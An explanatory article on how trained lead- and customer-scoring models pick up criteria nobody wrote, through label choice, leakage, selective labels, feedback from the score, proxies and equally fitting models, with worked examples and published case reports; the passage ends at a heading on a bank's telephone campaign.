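# Unstated rules in learned customer rankings, and how to audit them

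## How a sales score is learned, and what counts as an unstated rule

Lead scoring means giving each potential buyer a number and sorting the list by that number, so that salespeople know whom to call first. A lead is a person or company that might buy but has not yet. Companies also score existing customers, for example by the probability that they will leave or fail to pay, and the term customer scoring covers both. Companies score leads because marketing brings in far more of them than a sales team can call, and most, as Rijo points out in *Explaining lead scoring* (2026), will never buy.

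In the older method, people write down the criteria. Many products now train a statistical model on past sales instead, and the training sets the weights. Nobody then has a list of the criteria, and some of them may reflect how the company kept its records rather than who would buy.

### Points set by hand

In a points table, someone decides how many points each fact about a lead is worth. *Get Started with Lead Scoring*, from the software company Salesforce, describes an example firm that adds 10 points for a visit to the price page, 5 for a white paper download and 5 for a submitted form. The firm subtracts 10 for a visit to the jobs page, presumably because the visitor wants work. Its marketing manager also wants to reward leads who both submit a form and download a white paper, so she writes an explicit rule that gives them 50 extra points. The software adds this bonus to the basic points,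 so the two actions together are worth 60.

Rijo works through a table with a threshold of 65 points. A lead gets 20 points for being a director, and 15 each for working at a firm with between 200 and 1,000 staff, being in an industry the seller is targeting, and having attended a webinar. A lead with all four reaches 65 and goes to a salesperson, while the same lead without the webinar has 50 and waits. Anyone who has the table can redo the sum and work out what would have changed the result.

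*The relevance of lead prioritization* (González-Flores, Rubiano-Moreno and Sosa-Gómez, 2025) includes the scoring table of a real software company, which gave 30 points for requesting a quote and 35 for using a "call to action" such as a button on the website. The paper notes that such tables usually lack statistical validation.

Some products fall between the two methods. Ramanujam's *Machine Learning Driven Sales and Marketing for Everyone with Einstein Behavior Scoring* describes a 2019 Salesforce product in which experts set the weights and how quickly old activity lost value, so that one email click today could count as much as five clicks nine months ago. The engineers had few ways to check such scores other than asking customers what they thought of them. HubSpot's *Build contact lead scores with AI* describes the current version of the company's marketing software, in which a trained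 model proposes criteria and points that the user can edit before turning the score on.

### Features, labels and test data

A fully learned score comes from a model trained on closed cases. Each case has features (the model's inputs, such as company size and visits to the price page) and a label (the recorded outcome, such as "won" or "lost"). Training adjusts the model's settings so that its scores match the labels as closely as possible.

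Rezazadeh (2020), in *A Generalized Flow for B2B Sales Predictive Modeling*, started with 25,578 closed sales opportunities at a global consulting firm, which had won about 58 per cent of them. Each record had 20 fields, including the type of work, the client, the contract value and the employee in charge of the sale. Rezazadeh then computed more features from the firm's history, such as the past win rate for each client, location and employee, and ended up with 137. One employee in the paper's sample table has 1,908 opportunities and no losses. A model that uses this win rate as an input can rank a new opportunity near the top because of the employee in charge, even though nobody at the firm decided that this should affect the ranking.

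The label that a sales score is trained to predict is a choice, and it need not be a purchase. Microsoft's *Configure predictive lead scoring* calls for at least 40 leads that staff marked "qualified" and 40 that they marked "disqualified". González-Flores and colleagues also trained on "qualified opportunity", although their records included a separate field for opportunities won. HubSpot lets the user pick which change of stage counts as success. A model trained on "qualified" predicts what the company's own staff will decide about a lead, so its scores will reflect any habits in the staff's past decisions.

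Leads that have not bought yet are also hard to label. Ramanujam and colleagues measured the time by which 90 per cent of eventual converts had converted, rounded it down to 30, 90, 180 or 365 days, and counted everyone who had waited longer as a failure. They left out more recent leads. *Sales pipeline win propensity prediction* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2015), from IBM Research, counted both lost and pending cases as "not won" at the end of a quarter. Either method can record a slow buyer as a non-buyer, which lowers the scores of similar leads.

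To see whether a model works on cases outside its training data, builders hold some back as test data. Rezazadeh drew 30 per cent at random and later collected 846 newly closed opportunities. Microsoft uses the most recent 20 per cent, according to *View the accuracy and performance of predictive scoring models*. Later cases are a better test because a model in use always scores leads that come after its training. Rezazadeh also calculated the win rates from the whole dataset before splitting it, so the features included outcomes from the test cases. This is leakage, which means training a model on information that would be unavailable for a real prediction. Even without leakage, a test on later cases shows only that a pattern persisted, so a pattern that comes from odd record-keeping will pass if the company keeps its records the same way.

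### How trees build a combination

Gradient-boosted trees are a common choice for this work. González-Flores and colleagues compared fifteen classifiers, and gradient boosting did best. Rezazadeh and the Salesforce engineers both used XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about a case. The answers lead to an end point, called a leaf, which holds a number. Boosting starts with the same score for everyone, then adds small trees one at a time, each correcting part of the remaining error. Rezazadeh writes the prediction after *t* trees as the prediction after *t* − 1 trees plus the output of tree *t*.

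The size of each correction has a simple form. For yes-or-no outcomes, with *p* as the current probability for a case, the number in a leaf is

(actual buyers − expected buyers) / (sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the leaf + λ)

where λ is a penalty that keeps leaves with few cases from making large corrections. The unit is log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose a company has records of 400 leads, of whom 75 bought. Every lead starts at 18.75 per cent. With λ set to 1, the first tree makes these corrections:

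| 100 leads in each group | Bought | Correction (log-odds) | Prediction after one tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company, no visit to price page | 10 | −0.54 | 11.9% |
| Small company, visit | 40 | +1.31 | 46.1% |
| Large company, no visit | 20 | +0.08 | 20.0% |
| Large company, visit | 5 | −0.85 | 9.0% |

Across all 400 leads, those who visited the price page bought more often than those who did not (22.5 per cent against 15), so a person setting points from these averages would add points for a visit regardless of company size. The tree splits on company size first, because size separates buyers from non-buyers better, and then on visits within each size. These three splits are enough to put large companies that visited the price page at the bottom of the list, although nobody specified that combination. Those visitors may have been competitors, or the sales team may never have called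 them back, but the corrections are the same in both cases. The second tree then starts from the remaining errors. For instance, it will lower the score of the second group, which is now 46.1 per cent although only 40 per cent bought.

Real models usually shrink each correction and use many more trees. A tree with three levels of questions has up to eight leaves, each defined by a combination of three conditions. The final score is a sum over all the trees.

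Yan and colleagues instead used logistic regression, partly because the business side wanted something easy to follow. Logistic regression gives each feature one weight and adds up the weighted features, so it includes a combination of features only if someone supplies that combination as a feature. They built the combinations by hand, multiplying the week of the quarter by the sales stage, the age of the lead or the person who owned it.

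### Probabilities or order

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, and the choice of loss decides what the finished score means.

Log loss evaluates each lead separately, which is why people call the method pointwise. If the model gives a lead probability *p*, the loss is −log(*p*) when the lead buys and −log(1 − *p*) when it does not. A forecast of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the lead buys and 2.30 if it doesn't. Over many leads, the average loss is lowest when the forecasts match the real frequencies, so about one in five leads with a score of 0.2 should buy.

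Pairwise training compares two leads at a time. If lead *i* should rank above lead *j*, and their scores are s_i and s_j, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

The loss is 0.13 when *i* is two points ahead and 2.13 when *i* is two points behind. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same loss as scores of 103 and 101. Training therefore determines the order of the leads but not what a score means. A score of 3 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of buying, so a manager cannot forecast sales by adding up the scores of the top hundred leads.

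Training on pairs is attractive when few leads buy, as with cars and houses, because each buyer can be paired with every non-buyer. Fifty buyers and 950 non-buyers make 47,500 pairs. *Rethinking Sales Lead Scoring with LLM-based Hierarchical Preference Ranking* (2026) combines pointwise training with a pairwise loss known as Bradley-Terry, and takes the stages of the sale into account when forming pairs. According to Ramanujam, Salesforce ran an XGBoost model alongside its ordinary classifiers to rank leads by how soon they were likely to convert.

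### Lift and AUC

Builders then have to judge the ranking, and accuracy is a poor measure when buyers are rare. In the data of González-Flores and colleagues, a dummy classifier that found no qualified leads was still right 88 per cent of the time.

Lift is the rate of buying among the top-scored cases divided by the overall rate. If 50 of 1,000 leads buy, and 20 of those buyers are among the 100 highest-scored leads, the lift is 20 per cent divided by 5 per cent, or 4. Yan and colleagues used a related measure, the cumulative gain curve, which plots the share of all wins captured against the share of leads contacted. In the example, the top 10 per cent of leads capture 40 per cent of the wins, and dividing 40 by 10 gives the same lift of 4.

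AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks the whole list. It is the chance that a randomly chosen buyer ranks above a randomly chosen non-buyer, or the equivalent for whatever outcome the company labels instead of buying. If two buyers score 90 and 40, and three non-buyers score 70, 30 and 20, the buyer ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. Random order gives 0.5 on average, and perfect order gives 1.

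Lift and AUC are calculated from the scores and the labels, without the features. Two models that produce the same order therefore get the same lift and AUC, even if one ranks by the client's budget and the other by the salesperson's name. Different models can also have the same AUC without producing the same results. In the results of González-Flores and colleagues, two methods, gradient boosting and AdaBoost, both reached an AUC of 0.9891, but gradient boosting found 95.9 per cent of the qualified leads and AdaBoost found 93.8 per cent.

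The AUC of 0.9891 may also be misleading. The article lists "lead status" among the most important features and says its values are open, won and lost. If staff filled in that field after the outcome was known, the model was partly using the outcome to predict itself, which would raise the AUC. Microsoft's software marks a model "not ready to publish" when its AUC falls below a threshold. Such a check catches models that rank leads poorly, but it misses those that score well while relying on a bad rule.

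### What sales software uses now

Several large vendors train a separate model on each client company's own records. SAP's *Leveraging Machine Learning for Intelligent Sales and Lead Scoring* describes building each client's model from converted and declined leads. Rijo reported in September 2026 that Salesforce requires at least 1,000 leads from the previous 200 days and 120 conversions to build a client's own model, and otherwise uses a global model built from many clients' data.

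Language models play two different roles in customer ranking, one of which is to produce the score. At the Chinese car maker Li Auto, Sun, Liu and Song (2025), in *asLLR*, trained a language model on tabular data and the written records of contacts between salespeople and customers. They report an AUC of 0.8127, 0.0231 above the older method, and about 9.5 per cent more sales in an online comparison. These are the company's own figures. When free text is an input, the score may depend on how a salesperson phrases a note.

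The other role is closer to that of a junior salesperson. Microsoft's Sales Qualification Agent, on general release since October 2025, looks up each lead on the web, writes to it and can disqualify it. It ran on the language model GPT-4.1 mini when Microsoft tested it that December, according to *Dynamics 365 sets the bar for agentic sales qualification on new benchmark*. The client company configures the criteria, such as budget, need and timeline, according to Microsoft's technical companion piece. These criteria are stated, but how the language model applies them to a particular lead is not. The agent has not replaced the numerical score, and Microsoft's *Explore lead qualification in Dynamics 365* teaches both as parts of one product.

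### Unstated rules, and three meanings of "opaque"

An unstated rule is a pattern in a trained model's scores that its builders neither wrote nor asked for. "Large companies that visited the price page score lowest" is an example. The 50-point bonus in the Salesforce example is not an unstated rule, because the marketing manager wrote it. Yan's regression is a borderline case. Its builders asked for the combination of week and owner, but they did not ask for any particular seller's leads to fall in the ranking toward the end of the quarter. If the fitted weights had that effect, it would count as an unstated rule.

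An unstated rule is defined only by the model's behaviour and is identified by comparing scores across cases. Finding one does not imply that the model or the people who built it intended the rule, or that the rule is a mistake. Microsoft's *Predictive lead scoring in Dynamics 365 Sales Insights* describes a search for patterns "statistically associated with the outcome of a lead". Such a pattern may be sound, since companies that are about to buy do look at prices. It may also rest on a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for another, in which case its worth depends on what the proxy stands for. An audit separates the acceptable rules from the rest by systematically checking which criteria a model uses and whether they suit its purpose.

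People often call these models opaque, and the word can mean that the builders do not know the rule, that they know it but do not disclose it, or that the model is too complex to read.

Even a simple model can learn something its builders are unaware of. A regression with thirty weights fits on one page, but its builders may still not know that the weight on a region code comes from a single office that never recorded its lost sales.

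Whether something is secret depends on who is asking. A company that gets its scores from Salesforce's global model relies on records from other businesses. *Set Up Sales Cloud Einstein* (2023) describes these records only as anonymous. The company cannot inspect them, though Salesforce's engineers may know what they contain.

A score can be too complex to understand even when nothing is secret and its builders are willing to explain it. Rezazadeh's final score is a weighted average of 35 boosted models, each a sum of trees. A salesperson given every split in every tree would still not know why one client ranked above another.

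## Theory: why training produces criteria that nobody wrote

Nothing in a model's training refers to why the company wants a ranking, so any pattern in the records that brings the scores closer to the labels can become a criterion. Unwanted criteria can come from a label that differs from the goal, past decisions that influenced the labels, leakage, proxies, or an arbitrary choice among models that fit equally well. All five can affect the same model.

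### The label differs from the goal

A sales manager wants to know who would buy if someone called, but the records hold only "won" or "lost". *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls such a recorded outcome a proxy label, because it stands in for the outcome people care about. A model trained on a proxy label predicts the proxy, so any differences between the proxy and the real goal carry over into the ranking.

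Siegel and Albert (2023), in *To Avoid Wasting Money on Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two kinds of sales model. A model for a mailing campaign predicts whether people will buy if the company contacts them, because everyone in its training data received the same mailing. A lead-scoring model predicts whether people will buy given how the sales team has treated leads so far, which can range from no phone call to repeated calls and dinners. They saw one software company adopt a lead-scoring model despite their warning about this.

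A series of small, reasonable decisions can also lead to a label that no longer matches the goal. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), one researcher spent six months in 2017 working as a data scientist at an American e-commerce group. A subsidiary, which the paper calls CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

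The business team decided that a good lead was one that a dealer would finance. Few dealers told CarCorp which leads they had approved, so the team used credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of its leads. Market analysis suggested that approval became much more likely above a score of 500. "Quality" therefore meant a credit score above 500, and someone with a score of 510 and no interest in the dealer's cars would have counted as a good lead. The models did little better than chance, and CarCorp halted the project. If they had worked, dealers would have received leads ranked by credit but labeled as ranked by quality.

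Often several labels are defensible. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) points out that lenders must choose how many months of missed payments count as a default. It also describes a health-care system that used the cost of care as its label, which led to racial disparities that another label could have avoided. A software firm must similarly choose between "signed within 90 days" and "still a customer after two years". A model trained on the first label may favour buyers who cancel early.

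Test data cannot reveal the problem, because they carry the same label. Guerdan and colleagues note that a good test result shows that the model predicts the proxy, and that the link between proxy and goal needs separate evidence. One aid they recommend is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from Chouldechova and colleagues in which you assume that a model predicts the label perfectly and ask what worries remain. A sales manager with a perfect forecast of "won" would still not know which calls had made a difference.

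### Past decisions shape the labels

Siegel and Albert give the example of a sales team that agrees its most promising leads are mid-size retailers with mostly physical shops. The team puts most of its effort into these retailers, so they make most of the purchases. To see how a model turns this habit into a criterion, suppose, with invented numbers, that sellers call 80 per cent of these retailers and 10 per cent of other leads, and that in both groups 20 per cent buy if called and 2 per cent buy if not.

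| | Mid-size retailers | Other leads |
|---|---|---|
| Leads | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leads that sellers call | 800 | 100 |
| Sales after a call (20%) | 160 | 20 |
| Sales without a call (2%) | 4 | 18 |
| Recorded conversion | 16.4% | 3.8% |

A model trained on these records scores retailers more than four times as high as other leads, although a call raises the chance of buying by 18 percentage points in both groups. Calling the 200 remaining retailers would bring 36 extra sales, while calling the 900 remaining other leads would bring 162.

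The ranking can even be the wrong way round. If 25 per cent of the other leads bought after a call, their recorded conversion would rise only from 3.8 to 4.3 per cent. Retailers would still rank far ahead, even though calling a retailer would achieve less than calling one of the other leads.

In the retailer example, the company knows the outcome for every lead, but the leads received unequal treatment. Guerdan and colleagues call this an intervention effect. A related problem, selective labels, arises when a past decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released that defendant. A lender similarly sees defaults only among people it lent to. In both cases, a count of the records will show that outcomes are missing, whereas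 the retailer's data look complete.

Missing outcomes can leave a wide range of possible answers. Suppose a lender accepted 60 per cent of the applicants from one region, and 10 per cent of those borrowers defaulted. Any share of the rejected 40 per cent might have defaulted, so the default rate for all applicants lies between 6 and 46 per cent. Statisticians call this partial identification. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges like this for cases where the decision-maker saw information that isn't in the records. To get a single answer, it has to assume that the recorded features account for which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case had some chance of having its outcome recorded.

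The same difficulty limits what a company can learn from a log of its sales calls. With a log, it could restrict the comparison to leads that sellers called, and in the example it would find 20 per cent in both groups. But sellers may have called the people who sounded keen in an email that the model never received. Those people would have bought more often even without a call, so the comparison would overstate the effect of a call.

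Standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that this is so even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. In sales, for example, a correction might give extra weight to the few small firms that sellers called, but it can't do so if they called none. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some gaps with the experts' own decisions wherever experts consistently agree. That may work for doctors who agree for good reasons, but the sellers in the retailer example also agree, and the method would copy the sellers' habit into the labels.

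Selective labels make a model harder to evaluate as well as to train. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, so a test on those cases can mislead. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes selective labels as pervasive wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out, as lead qualification does. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the new model is meant to improve. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medicine has long called this problem verification bias. A diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is when doctors confirm the disease only in patients they selected for further examination.

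### When the score directs the calls

Once a company uses the score, the score influences the next set of labels. Suppose the sales team in the example has another 2,000 leads next quarter and time for 900 calls. It follows the ranking, so all 900 calls go to retailers. The recorded conversion rate rises to 18.2 per cent for retailers and falls to 2 per cent for other leads. A model retrained on these records scores retailers nine times as high as other leads.

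The team makes 202 sales in the second quarter, the same as in the first, because a call works equally well in both groups. Yet the model appears to have improved, because its AUC rises from 0.67 to 0.72 (with company type as its only feature and ties counting as half). In the third quarter the team makes the same calls, and the records confirm the score again.

Perdomo and colleagues studied this situation in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that result from its own use gives the same model. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a performatively stable model under certain conditions, including that the data react only weakly to changes in the model.

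A model can be stable without being good. In the variant where 25 per cent of the other leads would buy after a call, the stable ranking still sends all 900 calls to retailers and brings 202 sales per quarter, while sending those calls to the other group would bring 247. The company's records don't show the missing 45 sales, because nobody calls the leads that would have supplied them. Real sales teams follow scores less strictly than this, and every seller who ignores the ranking adds some evidence about the leads at the bottom.

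### Leakage

The retailer rule uses a fact that the company has when it scores a lead, whereas leaked information is missing at that point. To prevent leakage, *Leakage in data mining* (2012) recommends strictly separating what a model may learn from and what it has to predict. A simple sales example is a field that staff fill in after a deal closes, such as a billing address. A model trained on closed deals will treat the address as a strong sign of a sale, but no open lead has one.

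Other leaks are harder to spot. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, describe how they won a 2008 competition to detect breast cancer from features of X-ray images. The patients' ID numbers predicted the disease, probably because the organisers had combined data from several sources. Among the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 36 per cent had cancer, compared with 1 per cent of the 414 patients numbered between 100,000 and 500,000. The pattern also held in the test data, so using it improved the team's result.

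A company can create the same pattern when it takes over a competitor and merges the two customer databases. If the competitor kept records only of people who bought, a range of customer numbers will predict buying almost perfectly. The model will then rank a new lead higher if its number falls in that range.

Builders can also include a leak without knowing it. In a second 2008 competition, on pneumonia in hospital patients, the organisers deleted the diagnosis codes that revealed the answer, but the deletions left traces. Rosset and colleagues estimated that these traces alone gave an AUC of 0.84, while the runner-up's whole model reached 0.83. The winning model reached 0.88 with or without a feature that described the leak, so the team concluded that its automatic feature-building program had probably found the traces on its own.

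Leakage is common in published research. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) cites a survey that found it in more than 290 papers across 17 fields. Some forms of leakage mainly distort the test result. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026) examines a public dataset of 7,043 customers of a fictional phone company. Researchers use the dataset to predict who will cancel. Because relatively few customers do, many researchers add artificial cancelling customers by interpolating between real ones. Roy found that doing this before setting aside the test data raised F1, a measure that combines missed cancellations and false alarms, by 13.1 percentage points. About 36 per cent of the artificial customers were interpolations of customers in the test set.

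Target encoding is more likely to create a criterion. It replaces a category, such as the client's name, with the average outcome in that category, as Rezazadeh did with the win rates of clients and employees. If a client has only one past opportunity, its win rate is the outcome of that opportunity. With ten opportunities, each outcome still makes up a tenth of the average used to predict it. A model trained on such averages will give far too much weight to the win rates of clients with few past opportunities.

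*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) tested this while comparing five kinds of leakage on eight tabular datasets and three model families. Each leaky run was paired with a clean run on the same split. For target encoding, the experimenters added a category that carried no information. Encoding it before the split still made the results look better, and the effect grew as categories had fewer cases. Sales records contain many categories with few cases, since most companies have a long list of clients with one or two deals each.

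### Proxies

A company that dislikes a criterion may delete the feature behind it, but other features can carry the same information. In a linear model the transfer follows a simple formula. Suppose the score is *a* × company size + *b* × number of licences requested, and that the best estimate of size from licences is *c* × licences. If the builders delete size and refit the model, the weight on licences changes from *b* to

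*b* + *a* × *c*

With *a* = 2, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8, the weight rises from 0.5 to 2.1. Large companies still rank high, although company size is no longer in the model.

Several features together can also replace a deleted one. In the phone company data, the total amount billed to a customer is almost exactly the monthly charge multiplied by the number of months as a customer. When Roy deleted the total, accuracy fell by only 0.18 percentage points. Roy suggests checking before training whether other features explain more than 95 per cent of any feature's variation. Three features in data from an Iranian phone company exceeded that limit. A bank's customer data did not show the same pattern, so the amount of redundancy depends on the records.

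A deleted feature can't always be recovered from the others. CarCorp tried to reconstruct credit scores from the rest of its data, including age, income and housing costs, and failed. According to its business analyst, two people could look the same on every recorded fact and have very different credit scores. Deleting the credit score from CarCorp's data would therefore have removed most of that information. To check whether a feature can be recovered, a company can train a model to predict it from the remaining features.

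A feature can also measure something other than what its name suggests. Kohavi and colleagues (2004), in *Lessons and Challenges from Mining Retail E-Commerce Data*, found an online shop with a surprisingly large number of female customers, some of whom had male names. The registration form defaulted to "female", and many people had not bothered to change it. In a model trained on that shop's data, "female" would partly mean "did not fill in the form carefully". A rule that appeared to be about gender might then be about how interested people were in the shop.

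### Many models fit equally well

So far the records have favoured the unwanted criterion. Sometimes they favour no criterion over another. Suppose a company has records of 200 leads, some of whom asked for a product demonstration and some of whom met a seller at a trade fair:

| Past leads | Number | Bought |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration and trade fair | 80 | 24 |
| Demonstration only | 10 | 2 |
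| Trade fair only | 10 | 2 |
| Neither | 100 | 5 |

A model that uses only demonstration requests assigns a probability of 28.9 per cent to leads who asked for a demonstration and 6.4 per cent to everyone else. A model that uses only trade fair attendance assigns 28.9 per cent to leads who attended and 6.4 per cent to those who did not. The two models have the same log loss, lift and AUC on these records. But a lead who asked for a demonstration and skipped the fair gets 28.9 per cent from the first model and 6.4 per cent from the second.

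A model with both features could score such leads at 20 per cent, their actual rate of buying. But the data contain only ten of them, so a penalty on small groups or a slightly different sample may determine whether it does. Real sales data have dozens of overlapping features, so there are many more ways to reach nearly the same fit.

Many different models can have about the same error but differ in which features matter. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a company, this means that a criterion may be part of the score because of chance in training, and that another run might have ranked the same customers differently.

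*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) shows why this matters after a model goes into use. A training procedure is underspecified, in the paper's terms, when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. In the paper's experiments, models that differed only in an arbitrary detail, such as the random numbers at the start of training, scored similarly on the usual test but behaved differently under new conditions. Likewise, in the sales example, if the company stops going to trade fairs, the model that uses only the fair gives every new lead 6.4 per cent, while the one that uses the demonstration can still tell leads apart.

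### Shortcuts

Research on image recognition studies much of this as shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes a shortcut as a solution that does well on the usual data but that nobody intended. In a standard example, a model meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds classifies them by whether the background is water. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines the idea formally. For a given task, people regard some features as relevant. A correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut if it relies on one.

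By this definition, a correlation can be spurious for one task and relevant for another. Water in the background is a shortcut for identifying birds by their bodies, but it would be relevant for identifying habitats. In sales, whether a customer is a retailer is relevant to forecasting revenue if the sellers keep working as before, but it is a shortcut for deciding whom to call.

The paper divides spurious correlations into those that exist in the world, such as waterbirds on water, and those that come from how the data was collected. The customer numbers from a merged database belong to the second group. The retailer rule doesn't fit neatly into either group. Retailers really did buy more, but they did so because the company called them.

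Models often rely on shortcuts even when better features are available. The loss measures only whether scores match labels, so it does not penalise a wrong reason that gives the right answer. A shortcut may also be easier to learn or less noisy than the better feature. For example, a customer's need for a product might appear only in sellers' notes, worded in many different ways, while the region code is short and always present. Training can then give more weight to region, even if need is what leads people to buy.

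Most research on shortcuts concerns images and text, although the paper mentions a model for sheet metal production that judged quality by the machine's speed instead of the forces on the metal. The 2026 measurements of target encoding and redundant features are more direct evidence for tables of customer data. They show that an uninformative category can appear useful, and that deleting a feature can barely change a model's accuracy.

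### Discovery or artefact

Companies train models partly because they hope to find criteria that nobody had thought of, so a surprising rule may be a discovery. Kohavi and colleagues report that a large car manufacturer changed its website after they analysed its data, and that revenue rose by 30 per cent as a result. They give little detail on how the manufacturer measured the increase.

A useful rule does not have to describe a cause, either. Rosset and colleagues accept a non-causal association if it is legitimately useful for prediction. A visit to the price page, for example, can be a sound criterion without causing anyone to buy. An audit that rejected every rule without a causal explanation would discard much of what makes a trained model useful.

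Some people go further and give the algorithm all the data they have. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the widely shared view behind this practice, that informative data will improve the predictions and the algorithm will discard the rest. The retailer example shows one way this view can fail. Without the feature "retailer", the model gives both groups the same score and its AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.5. It predicts the records less well, but it now correctly treats calls to the two groups as equally valuable.

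A rule is a discovery rather than an artefact if it still works when the company acts on it. The information it uses has to be available when the company scores a lead, and the pattern has to persist when the company changes how it keeps records or treats leads. How much has to persist depends on the use. For a revenue forecast, the retailer pattern has to hold only while sellers keep their habits, but a call list changes those habits, so the pattern has to hold after the change too. The billing address fails for both uses because the company gets it only after the sale.

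Kohavi and colleagues give several examples of patterns that analysts interpreted differently after a closer look. On one website, orders seemed to come five hours after visits because the clocks on two servers were set to different time zones. On other sites, visitors who used the search box stayed longer, partly because a search takes at least two page views and visits with only one page view can make up half the total. A strong correlation remained after the analysts removed those short visits, and they advised running an experiment to test whether searching caused the longer stays.

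They also found two opposite rules in one set of customer data. Customers who bought both online and in shops spent more on average than customers who bought only online, because a far larger share of them had bought more than five times. But among customers with the same number of purchases, the online-only group spent more. The channel alone therefore predicts higher spending for customers who use both, but once the number of purchases is known, it predicts higher spending for online-only customers.

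Theory can explain how each kind of rule arises, but not which mechanism produced a rule in a particular model. In the earlier example of boosted trees, large companies that visited the price page got a low score. That rule would be a discovery if the visitors were competitors, but would reflect a habit of the sales team if nobody had called them back.

The retailer rule is just as ambiguous. A second company might call every lead and find that 16.4 per cent of retailers and 3.8 per cent of others buy, because retailers need the product more. Without a call log, its records would be identical to the first company's, and training would produce the same scores. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes biased labels in general as "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data". A call log would distinguish the two companies, but it would not show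 whether sellers had chosen to call the keenest leads. To learn that, a company would have to decide at random whether to call some of its leads.

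## Case reports: unstated rules in customer scoring

In some published cases, an analyst found the rule in the model, while in others people inferred it from how a company had collected its data. The strength of a case depends more on this difference than on how striking the rule sounds.

### A model that may repeat the sellers' habits

The sales manager of a mid-size software company, whom Siegel and Albert call Bob, wanted to know which leads his team should pursue. One of the two authors arranged for a student to build him a prototype. The student trained gradient-boosted trees on past leads, some of which had become customers. Of the highest-scoring tenth of leads, 25 per cent bought within three months, compared with 5 per cent of all leads, a lift of five.

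For every 1,000 leads, the top 100 therefore contained 25 of the 50 buyers. A team that had been spreading its time evenly over all 1,000 might make five times as many sales for the same effort by working only on the top 100. But if Bob's sellers already spent most of their time on those 100, following the score would change very little.

Siegel and Albert think the model's unstated rule was probably something like "rank a lead higher if it is the kind our sellers already pursue". They infer this because each seller had decided how much attention to give each lead, which shaped the data. They did not inspect the model. The mid-size retailers in their article are a hypothetical example, so nobody has shown that Bob's model favoured retailers or any other kind of company.

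The model might still have helped, because sellers with hundreds of leads overlook some good ones and a score could bring those to their attention. A simple check would have been to ask the sellers to name their own top tenth before they saw the scores. If their list had been almost the same as the model's, the model would have added little.

Siegel and Albert urged Bob to collect more data and pay for a more sophisticated analysis. He thought he already had a great model and put it to use. As far as they knew in 2023, his team was still using it.

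### Information from after the purchase

Evidence of leakage can be firmer, because dates show whether a company could have had a piece of information in time. *Leakage in data mining* draws partly on its authors' own industry projects. It reports a case from IBM, which wanted to find companies likely to buy its software.

The software company C3 AI retells the case with dates. In 2010, data scientists at IBM built a model to predict, from facts about a company in 2006, whether it would be a customer four years later. They had no copies of the companies' websites from 2006, so they used the 2010 websites. By then some of the companies had bought IBM software, and words on their websites showed this. A company might, for instance, have named the product in a job advertisement. The model could then give a company a high score because it already used the software whose purchase the model was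 supposed to predict.

IBM had good reason to look at websites. Melville, Liu and colleagues report in *Finding New Customers Using Unstructured and Structured Data* that company website content can be a richer source than financial databases for identifying businesses that are a good match. IBM could also look up any new prospect's website, so the feature would have passed a check for availability alone. The problem was that the training data used websites from after the purchase, while a real prospect's website comes from before it.

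The dates make the leak clear, although C3 AI's account of them is second-hand. They don't show how much the leak changed IBM's ranking, because that depends on how heavily the model relied on the revealing words.

In an interview for Data Skeptic's *Predictive Models on Random Data*, Claudia Perlich, who had worked at IBM Research, describes a case from Amazon in which someone saw the rule a model had learned. Researchers at Amazon wanted to know which customers to target with jewellery, so they used people's spending in all other categories to predict whether they had bought any. The model predicted that people who had spent nothing in any other category were extremely likely to buy jewellery.

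The database contained only people who had bought something, so a customer with no other purchases must have bought jewellery. Suppose that, of 1,000 customers, 50 bought only jewellery, 50 bought jewellery and something else, and 900 bought only other things. Then everyone who spent nothing elsewhere bought jewellery, compared with 5.3 per cent of the rest. The rule is perfectly accurate for these records but useless for choosing whom to contact, because everyone it picks out has already bought jewellery.

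Perlich's remedy is to order the data by time. The company uses what each customer had bought up to a certain date to predict what they will buy in the following weeks or months. But this requires a date for every purchase, and customer databases often keep only a total for each category.

Perlich also points out that test data would not have exposed the rule, since the test customers come from the same database. She relies instead on her sense of how predictable people can be. A model at her advertising company gave about 5 per cent of people a probability above 90 per cent of clicking on an advertisement, and she did not believe that anyone could predict clicks that confidently. Such a suspicion gives the builders a reason to keep looking, but it does not identify the rule responsible. The rule in the Amazon case was specific enough for anyone to check the logic, even though Perlich was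 retelling other people's research.

### A bank's telephone campaign

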